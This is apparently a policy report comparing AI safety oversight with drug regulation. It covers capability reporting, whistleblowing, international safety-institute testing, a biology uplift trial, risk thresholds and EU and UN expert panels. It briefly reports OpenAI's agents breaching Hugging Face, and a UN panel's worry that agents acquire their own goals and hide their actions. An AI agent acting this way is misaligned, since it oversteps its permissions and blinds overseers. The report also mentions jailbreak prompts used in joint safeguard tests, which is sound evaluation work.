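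Government testers don't depend on the company for their next contract. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 deals separately with pre-release access. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena. Lena suggests a less demanding reform, a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim. Companies could still decide when to stop testing, but they would have to disclose that decision in a form officials could compare across companies.

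An audit could check whether a company had followed its own rules, but it would not catch a company whose rules required very little. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, calls the law's transparency insufficient, though it accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments.

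Employees may know what a report leaves out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on international limits to AI development, suggests regular interviews with researchers to check what they are working on. Inspectors could check capability reports the same way, by asking staff which tests they had wanted to run and whether a manager had stopped any of them early. Such interviews would work best in private, without the company's lawyers.

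SB 53 prohibits a company from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

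These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an alarming ability while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a safety researcher might hesitate to report an odd test result, because it is hard to know that early whether the danger is "specific and substantial". Hastings-Woodhouse, discussing a similar phrase in a federal whistleblower law, suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, which would suit early warning better.

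In Europe, the code lists a policy against retaliation as an example of a healthy company culture. The chairs thought existing legal protection was too weak and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office has since launched one, along with a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

These safeguards work best together because outside testers can find capabilities that a company missed, and employees can reveal ones that it hid. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would accept reports from both.

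### Are medicines a better comparison?

Legal medicines look like a closer match for this part of the problem. Their manufacturers are known, run their own trials, give the results to a regulator and must report side effects once the medicine is on sale. They have the same conflict of interest as AI developers, so regulators ask them to register trials in advance, which stops them from quietly dropping an unwelcome result, and inspect the places where trials happen. AI regulators could ask a developer to register its dangerous-capability tests before running them. That would deal with much of Martino Lena's complaint, because a company that stopped a test early would have to explain why.

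Patients and doctors can report side effects without going through the manufacturer. The AI Office's new channels could do a similar job if people use them.

The match is still imperfect. A medicines regulator decides whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The EU code requires some similar paperwork, but the developer makes that judgment about its own model and explains it to the AI Office, without needing approval. Drug trials can also concentrate on a medicine's stated uses, whereas people can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything.

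Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* rejects the comparison between AI and drugs. It argues that medicines are physical, expensive to develop and slow to reach the market, whereas almost anyone can adapt an AI model, copy it at no cost and release it within weeks. It adds that any approval process would be out of date before it finished, citing two major releases that Anthropic shipped within ten weeks.

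The argument about cost is much weaker for frontier companies, because the code's drafters expected at most about 15 of them. The argument about speed is a good objection to years of approval trials but a weaker one to capability reports, which a company can file without waiting for permission to release the model.

The objection about recall is partly wrong. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for every customer at once, which is easier than retrieving pills from millions of homes. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the enforcement actions the European Commission has been able to take since August 2026.

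But a recall can't retrieve copies that have already left the company's control. Barnett notes that a company might need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, while a thief could run it on a few. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that even if a company deletes a model it never released, it may be impossible to prove to other governments that no copies remain.

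People can also copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, without stealing the original. According to Fast Company, Anthropic says three Chinese companies used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The companies would have kept those exchanges even if Anthropic had later withdrawn Claude.

A medicines regulator that misses a side effect can later withdraw the medicine and prevent most of the remaining harm. An AI regulator has less chance to correct a mistake after release, so it has more reason to demand the developer's test results early and have its own experts repeat the important tests.

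## Safety institutes and the exchange of findings between states

When government testers find a dangerous ability in a model, other countries need to know, because companies usually sell the same model in many of them. The EU routinely exchanges findings about new drugs through a network that links its drugs agency, Europol, the European Medicines Agency and the Commission to national early warning systems. The UN drugs office's *Regional Early Warning Systems* counted 30 of these national systems when Britain was still an EU member. National focal points must report new drugs. They use a common form and attach the laboratory data that identified the substance, so that chemists in other countries can recognise it.

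### A network with no duty to report

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes. It began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its founding *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

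A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members took "safety" out of the group's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now concentrate on the science of measuring what a model can do. No law obliges them to share their findings with each other.

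In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to keep full logs and to record the model's version, the company serving it, the version of the test code and every setting. Testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may adapt their prompts to each model when they want to see its best performance. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. Those are the tests most likely to reveal a model that can hack a bank or advise a novice on weapons, though much of the advice would apply to agents too. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (UK AISI is the country's AI Security Institute.)

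As of February 2026, the members had not yet agreed on a template for reports or on what to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. CAISI has published a template that others can choose to use.

| | EU drug network | AI institute network |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, "without undue delay" | None |
| Common form | Yes | Shared advice, but no agreed form |
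| Data for recognising the hazard elsewhere | Laboratory data on the substance | Test settings and logs, if the tester shares them |
| Central body | The EUDA, which sends formal notifications | The UK as coordinator |
| Can other countries check a finding? | Usually, with the right equipment | Yes for open-weight models, but only with the developer's help for closed ones |

### What happened when institutes tested together

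The network has published three joint tests. The second, which Singapore led in early 2025, examined whether models' safeguards hold in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others tried to trick the model into dropping its rules. A third model judged each answer, and people at the institutes then graded the answers. On average, the human graders accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's.

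The machine judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the humans rejected 81, and the judge rejected only 41 of those. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported about half as many failures as one that used human graders. The Japanese team noted that graders could see the judge's verdicts while grading, so the true disagreement may have been larger.

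People also disagreed with each other. Graders in French and English read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on. Canada's team found that one copyright question didn't work under Canadian law because the poem it concerned, *The Waste Land*, had been out of copyright there since 2016. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers. Japan and Australia also ran the models themselves in Japanese and Mandarin, on slightly different computing setups, but Vij and colleagues write much more about disagreement between graders than about disagreement between institutes running the same test.

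The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the US, although the testers used hacking software built by the US centre, CAISI.

One half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, the first behaved safely in 46% of cases and the second in 23%. Ratings by two machine judges differed from those of the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The human graders also had trouble agreeing with each other, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Canada's chapter of the report gives the first agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives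 it as 60%, perhaps because the two teams treated unclassifiable answers differently.

Canada's team also noticed that the agents often failed to use their tools in Farsi and so left harmful tasks unfinished. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. A good safety score can therefore reflect weak ability, which matters to a country whose language the developers have neglected.

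The other half tested hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 exercises from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline setup and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. (The report identifies the affected model as E in its analysis and F in its key findings.)

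Chance also affected the results. The models attempted each exercise ten times, and on 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If two institutes had each tried the same one of these exercises once, they could easily have reported opposite results without either making a mistake. Faults in the test computers, such as missing files, also appeared in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's, so some of those failures may reflect the test more than the model.

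Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and later hacking tests by McFadyen and colleagues, which used far higher limits, support that warning. Institutes that agree on a token limit will have to keep raising it as models improve.

### Who can check a finding

Some members of the AI network may be unable to check a warning themselves, whereas European laboratories usually can with a drug. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked at what each member did in the three joint tests and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, started by grading answers and later wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but there is no record of it running a model.

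Adan and colleagues say this doesn't prove that Kenya was unable to run the tests alone. They distinguish contributing to a test from controlling the computers, money and model access it depends on. If Kenya received a warning from London, it might have to accept it without checking. It would also struggle to send a warning of its own about, say, a model that runs convincing scams in Kiswahili, unless a richer institute agreed to run the test.

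### The British and American institutes

The members with the best access to unreleased models are the UK and the US. The British institute has tested models since November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available. It argues that a state body can also use national security information that private testers lack. The institute relies on developers' promises of access to their technology, which eight companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made by April 2024, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*. It publishes research and a report on trends in frontier AI, and some of its papers name the models tested, including the one on Mythos Preview's simulated network attacks.

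CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

The often repeated figure of more than 40 CAISI evaluations comes from NIST's announcement of those agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026). It includes tests of advanced models that were still unreleased, but the agreements cover work before and after release, so the figure doesn't mean that CAISI checked 40 models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, including in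 classified settings.

Outsiders see little of this testing. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, CAISI published an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026, according to the website Doolpa (2026).

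In May, CAISI was the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order also asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service does not list NIST among the agencies developing the cyber test. NIST has a part in a separate plan for companies to disclose their models voluntarily, but the Treasury leads that plan. CAISI's role in cyber testing therefore looks smaller than it did in May, at least on paper.

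This may make international exchange harder. A standards institute can publish its methods and discuss them with Singapore or Kenya, but an intelligence agency shares secrets with only a few allies. Four of the network's ten members (the US, the UK, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

### Why institutes keep results to themselves

A safety institute usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unlike a police laboratory, which can test drugs without the dealer's consent. If access is voluntary, a company that dislikes how an institute handles its secrets can stop cooperating, so the institute has a reason to be discreet. The Congressional Research Service points out that voluntary access also leaves gaps when a major developer declines to take part.

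Developers want to protect their models' parameters and training methods, while testers want to keep their questions out of training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect testers particularly badly. Sending the questions to nine other institutes would add nine more places where they could leak.

Some results are dangerous to share because, for example, a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes sorting biology results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private, and sharing a result more widely only when there is high confidence that it's safe. This caution is sensible for detailed methods, but it would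 be a poor reason to withhold the bare fact that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Governments also compete. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that it is in both institutes' interest to share some kinds of information with the international network of safety institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. She has a point, since the UK and the US have the frontier companies and the other members would mostly receive information. But case-by-case decisions delay the most sensitive findings the most.

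Trust between allies has weakened too. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some experts and policymakers at a private meeting in Ottawa doubted that the US was acting in good faith on AI safety. It also reports that advocates wanted a coalition of "middle powers", perhaps led by Canada, to set guardrails instead. Such a coalition could freely share findings on open-weight models, but it would have little access to unreleased American models.

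### China and the incident channel

China, which produces the strongest open-weight models, is not a member of the network. The institutes can download and test those models without asking for permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, but they have no such access to models that Chinese companies haven't released.

In September 2026 the US and China made a more limited agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

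A near disaster may have helped bring about talks on AI between the United States and China. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces had aircraft in the air and were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York two days later. Neither government has linked the two events, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

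As of late September the channel was only a concept, according to Wang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, but no Chinese office had clearly taken responsibility for responding. The two sides also disagreed about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China did not want the US to set the threshold alone. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency occurs. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

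If the channel worked, it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. But it would not serve the same purpose as a drug notification, because the agreement covers only incidents. Neither side has promised to tell the other when a laboratory test reveals a dangerous capability.

### A minimum protocol

The institutes could exchange useful warnings without sharing everything. Canada's AI Safety Institute has already set out what a good test report should contain, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the country's industry department published. Together with the network's guidance and the lessons of the joint tests, it suggests a short notice with the following contents:

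- **The finding.** Members would agree in advance on a few definitions of dangerous capabilities, and on a deadline for reporting a model that meets one.
- **The model.** The notice would give its exact version, the hash of its files if it is open-weight, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers it ran on. NAAIMES warns that different companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities.
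- **The setup.** This would include the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and the scoring method.
- **The result and its uncertainty.** In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right might get anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. The notice would also list any known faults in the test.
- **A reference score.** The sender would run an agreed open-weight model on the same test.
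- **Who may see it.** ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.
- **A reply.** Each recipient would say by a fixed date whether it had reproduced the finding, failed to do so or been unable to try.

Suppose Singapore's institute reports that a new open-weight model can break into 12 of 50 test programs. London's institute downloads the same files, but finds that the model can break into only five. If both institutes get the same score for a shared reference model, a broken setup is a less likely explanation, and they can compare token limits and prompts. Singapore's institute wouldn't have to reveal the flaws the model found. For the most sensitive tests, it could describe how it built the questions and include a few harmless examples.

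Sharing a notice about a closed model also requires the developer's permission. The UK and CAISI could ask developers to accept a clause in their access agreements that lets an institute send the notice to other members, even if the model itself is not shared. Some companies would refuse, but other governments would then at least know which companies' models they could expect no warning about.

Open-weight models are the easiest place to start, because every institute can have the same files and no developer can object. Chinese testers could take part on the same terms, without either country revealing anything about its companies' unreleased models.

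## Judging the danger of a capability on little evidence

Two institutes can agree that a model breaks into 12 of 50 test programs and still disagree about how dangerous the model is. The test doesn't measure whether this ability would help a real attacker, or how much damage an attacker is likely to do with it.

### Ability, help and harm

Drug assessors face the same gaps, and fill each one with a different kind of evidence.

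| Question | For a new drug | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Pharmacology, such as how strongly the compound acts on opioid receptors | Test scores |
| What happens when people use it? | Toxicity in users, from poisonings and deaths | Trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't |
| How likely and how grave is the harm? | Spread, from seizures and surveys of users | Estimates of who would misuse the model and what they could achieve |

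Evidence that a model has an ability is easily mistaken for evidence that people can use it to cause harm. The best models already beat experts on some written tests of laboratory know-how, and a minister who hears this may conclude that a terrorist with a chatbot can now make a virus. Similarly, a compound that acts powerfully on opioid receptors in a dish will cause very few deaths if nobody sells it.

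Most of the evidence AI assessors have is about a model's abilities, because an institute can run the same test hundreds of times. Drug assessors can judge spread much better, because they can count drug seizures and deaths. Nobody can count the attacks that a new model will make possible, and no government would want to wait for a count of the worst ones.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The recruits came to a real laboratory for four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

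Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone got four hours of training in how to use AI models, but no biology training beyond safety rules. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

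The five tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

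The models were less useful for assembling DNA because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI became somewhat less confident in it, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

This trial's null result is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate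 by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined attacker might use the models better than these novices, 40% of whom never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and better models have appeared since.

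### "We cannot rule it out"

One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released shortly before under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. According to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that the model gave dangerous help with weapons.

This reasoning reverses the usual burden of proof. The company assumes that a new model could be dangerous and looks for evidence that it isn't. If the model does badly on written questions about viruses, despite a serious effort to get good answers, it probably won't be much use to someone building a weapon. If it does well, the company still doesn't know whether the model would help someone in a real laboratory, but it applies the safeguards anyway. Cheap written tests can clear a weak model, but establishing that a strong one is dangerous takes something like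 Hong's trial.

The safeguards may still have been justified, because the trial's range of plausible effects includes a benefit that would worry a biosecurity official. But the trial also shows how much weaker a claim "we cannot rule it out" is than "it works", and a short warning can easily leave out that difference.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic came to the same conclusions about Opus 5 in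 July. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic therefore handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025 it adopted stricter safeguards because it was unsure about the lower danger, but in 2026 it classified the model as below the higher threshold despite being unsure about that danger too. It had found the question "much less clear", which hardly ruled the danger out. Anthropic could reply that a threshold loses its meaning if any doubt counts as crossing it, and that it kept strong protections in place regardless. Either position is defensible, but an official who reads "not CB-2" needs to know which rule the company applied.

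These judgments rest on less evidence than a reader would expect from the labels. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case rested on sessions in which people tried to get expert help from the model. The model failed to show good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May, several models earlier. Two experts examined the earlier Mythos Preview for chemical weapons, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's tests. They found it useful but incapable of new insights, though two other experts might have got more or less out of it.

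The trial doesn't contradict the CB-1 judgments. Hong and colleagues studied novices using models from mid-2025. The 2026 judgments concern stronger models, and CB-1 covers people who may have more training than those novices. The trial also has little bearing on CB-2, because a state weapons programme employs people who already know how to grow cells.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose 5% of new models cross some danger line, and a test flags 90% of those models but also 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. The percentages are invented, since nobody knows the error rates of real tests for dangerous capabilities.

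Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. That makes 140 alarms, and the share of them that are true is

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

If the test wrongly flagged only 2% of safe models, there would be 19 false alarms instead of 95:

45 ÷ (45 + 19) ≈ 70%

In the first case, an alarm is more likely to be wrong than right, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. An official who hears that a test is "90% accurate" may wrongly assume that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. How often alarms are right depends on which models are tested. If 30% of them were dangerous, as might be true of the few most capable, the original test's alarms would be right about 79% of the time.

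A second test is usually the easiest response to an alarm. If another institute ran a test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first institute's, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 true alarms and only 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones. About 81% of the confirmed alarms would then be correct. In practice, institutes that use the same questions and software tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test would help less than this. Requiring both tests to raise an alarm would also mean missing nearly 10 of the 50 dangerous models, instead of 5.

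One alert is a good reason to retest a model quickly, keep its records and perhaps delay a wider release, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban. Chemists seldom have to rely on so little evidence when they identify a drug, because a confirmed match to a reference standard leaves little room for error. Drug assessors face this problem later, when they must decide whether a handful of suspected poisonings means that a substance is dangerous.

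### The EU's scientific panel

In the EU, a panel of 60 independent experts is responsible for part of this judgment. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms and cover subjects such as model testing, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research groups and civil society.

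The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90 of the AI Act lets it do this when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, closer to the standard for reporting a new drug than to the standard for banning it.

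*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, must vote for an alert. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, test the model, request corrective measures or close the alert. The office can pause this period by asking for more information.

The panel has no right to request a company's files by itself. If the member leading a task wants them, a third of the panel must agree, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission gets the documents, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may read them, for a limited time. So when the evidence is confidential, at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for an alert would have to rely on what those three could tell them. Trade secrets need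 some protection, but these rules will make it hardest to raise an alert about a model that only its developer has seen.

Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. But the regulation provides pay only for tasks the office has requested, so they would apparently have to do it unpaid.

There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, then contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes that work and a 23 November discussion about which risks to study first, but doesn't mention an alert. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies.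 The panel may still have issued an unpublished alert, because the regulation doesn't expressly list alerts among the documents that must go on the panel's website.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts from August 2025, during the year before its full powers took effect. But the panel had no members until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months.

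### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts from all regions. The panel cannot send an alert that officials must answer. Its reports are meant to inform governments without telling them what to do, and don't cover military uses of AI. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single subject, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, on three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal that people didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer.

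This set of questions suits AI agents better than the one borrowed from drug monitoring. An agent that acts on its own can do harm without a human attacker, so a trial like Hong's, which measures how much a model helps a person, can't detect that danger. Assessors would have to study what the agent tries to do and what obstacles it faces. The panel is most worried that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to hide what they do.

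In the brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Officials could likewise avoid treating a clean safety test as evidence that a system is safe.

### Independence and evidence

Neither AI panel can get evidence as directly as the scientists who assess drugs for the EU. The EUDA's Scientific Committee works from seizures and hospital cases, but much of the evidence about a closed model belongs to the company under suspicion. Uuk summarises a November open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about computing power and test results.

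The two systems are more alike on independence. During their term, members of the EU panel can't work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their judgment, and they must publish their interests. The rule doesn't exclude former employees of AI companies. A stricter rule might shut out many of the people who know how frontier models work. Drug assessment doesn't have this problem because it doesn't rely on underground chemists for expertise.

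Both EU bodies depend on the institutions they advise. The drug committee belongs to the EUDA and waits for the Commission to request an assessment. The Commission chooses the AI panel's members and chair, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. But the AI panel has more freedom than the drug committee because it can raise an alert that the Commission would rather not receive, and the AI Office must then decide what to do with it.

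The alert system for AI has no counterpart to the committee's risk assessment. An alert records a suspicion. The AI Office may then order tests and ask panel members to carry them out, but the alert procedure doesn't require anyone to write a full judgment of the model's dangers against fixed criteria.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence is settled. The invented figures show when it pays. With 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, restricting every flagged model does more good than harm if missing a dangerous model would be more than about twice as bad as restricting a safe one:

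95 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.1

For a model that could help start an epidemic, the ratio is surely far higher than two. But the same calculation can justify almost any restriction. If a disaster would be a million times worse than a needless restriction, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would be enough to restrict a model, and no developer could show that its product was safer than that. A workable rule must also depend on some specific evidence, as the AI Act does by requiring a "concrete identifiable risk".

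People who would rather wait before acting can point to an inaccurate expert forecast. Before Hong's trial, a group of specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the central tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Governments that acted on the forecast would have been responding to an advantage that the trial didn't find. This is a good reason to distrust predictions based on written tests, but a weaker reason to expect newer models to be harmless, because forecasters could still underestimate them.

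Waiting is also slow. The trial began in late June 2025, and its results appeared nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. At that pace, a government that insisted on such a trial before acting would be judging a model that its developer had already replaced. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a broader argument against delay in July 2026. He told governments "do not wait" and warned that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and the public will have in the outcome (UN News, 2026).

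Precaution also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that this allowed the company to release the model for other purposes. But such a broad filter also blocks students and vaccine researchers. If most of the alarms behind such restrictions prove false, researchers will resent the restrictions and officials may not take the next alarm seriously.

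A narrower restriction reduces these drawbacks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Drug control makes a similar exception when it lets licensed laboratories handle otherwise illegal substances. The company can also loosen the safeguards if later tests are reassuring, or tighten them within hours if they aren't.

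This works only while the model stays on the company's computers, so the case for acting on uncertain evidence is strongest just before an open-weight release. Waiting a few weeks for a second test would somewhat disadvantage the developer, but it could still publish the model afterwards.

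## What to put on the list: models, capabilities or thresholds

When officials decide to act against a danger, they must write down exactly what their decision covers. A restriction on "Mythos 5" might be too narrow to cover Mythos 5.1, while one on "models that can hack" might apply to almost every model on sale. Drug legislators have faced this problem for decades. They define what they control in three main ways, each with a known weakness.

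### Names, families and lookalikes

The simplest way to write a drug list is to name each substance. The main US drug law sorts drugs into five schedules, and nearly all its duties and penalties depend on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). Names make the list clear because a chemist can test whether a powder matches one. But a producer can avoid the listing by altering the molecule, as importers did when they replaced 3-MMC with 2-MMC.

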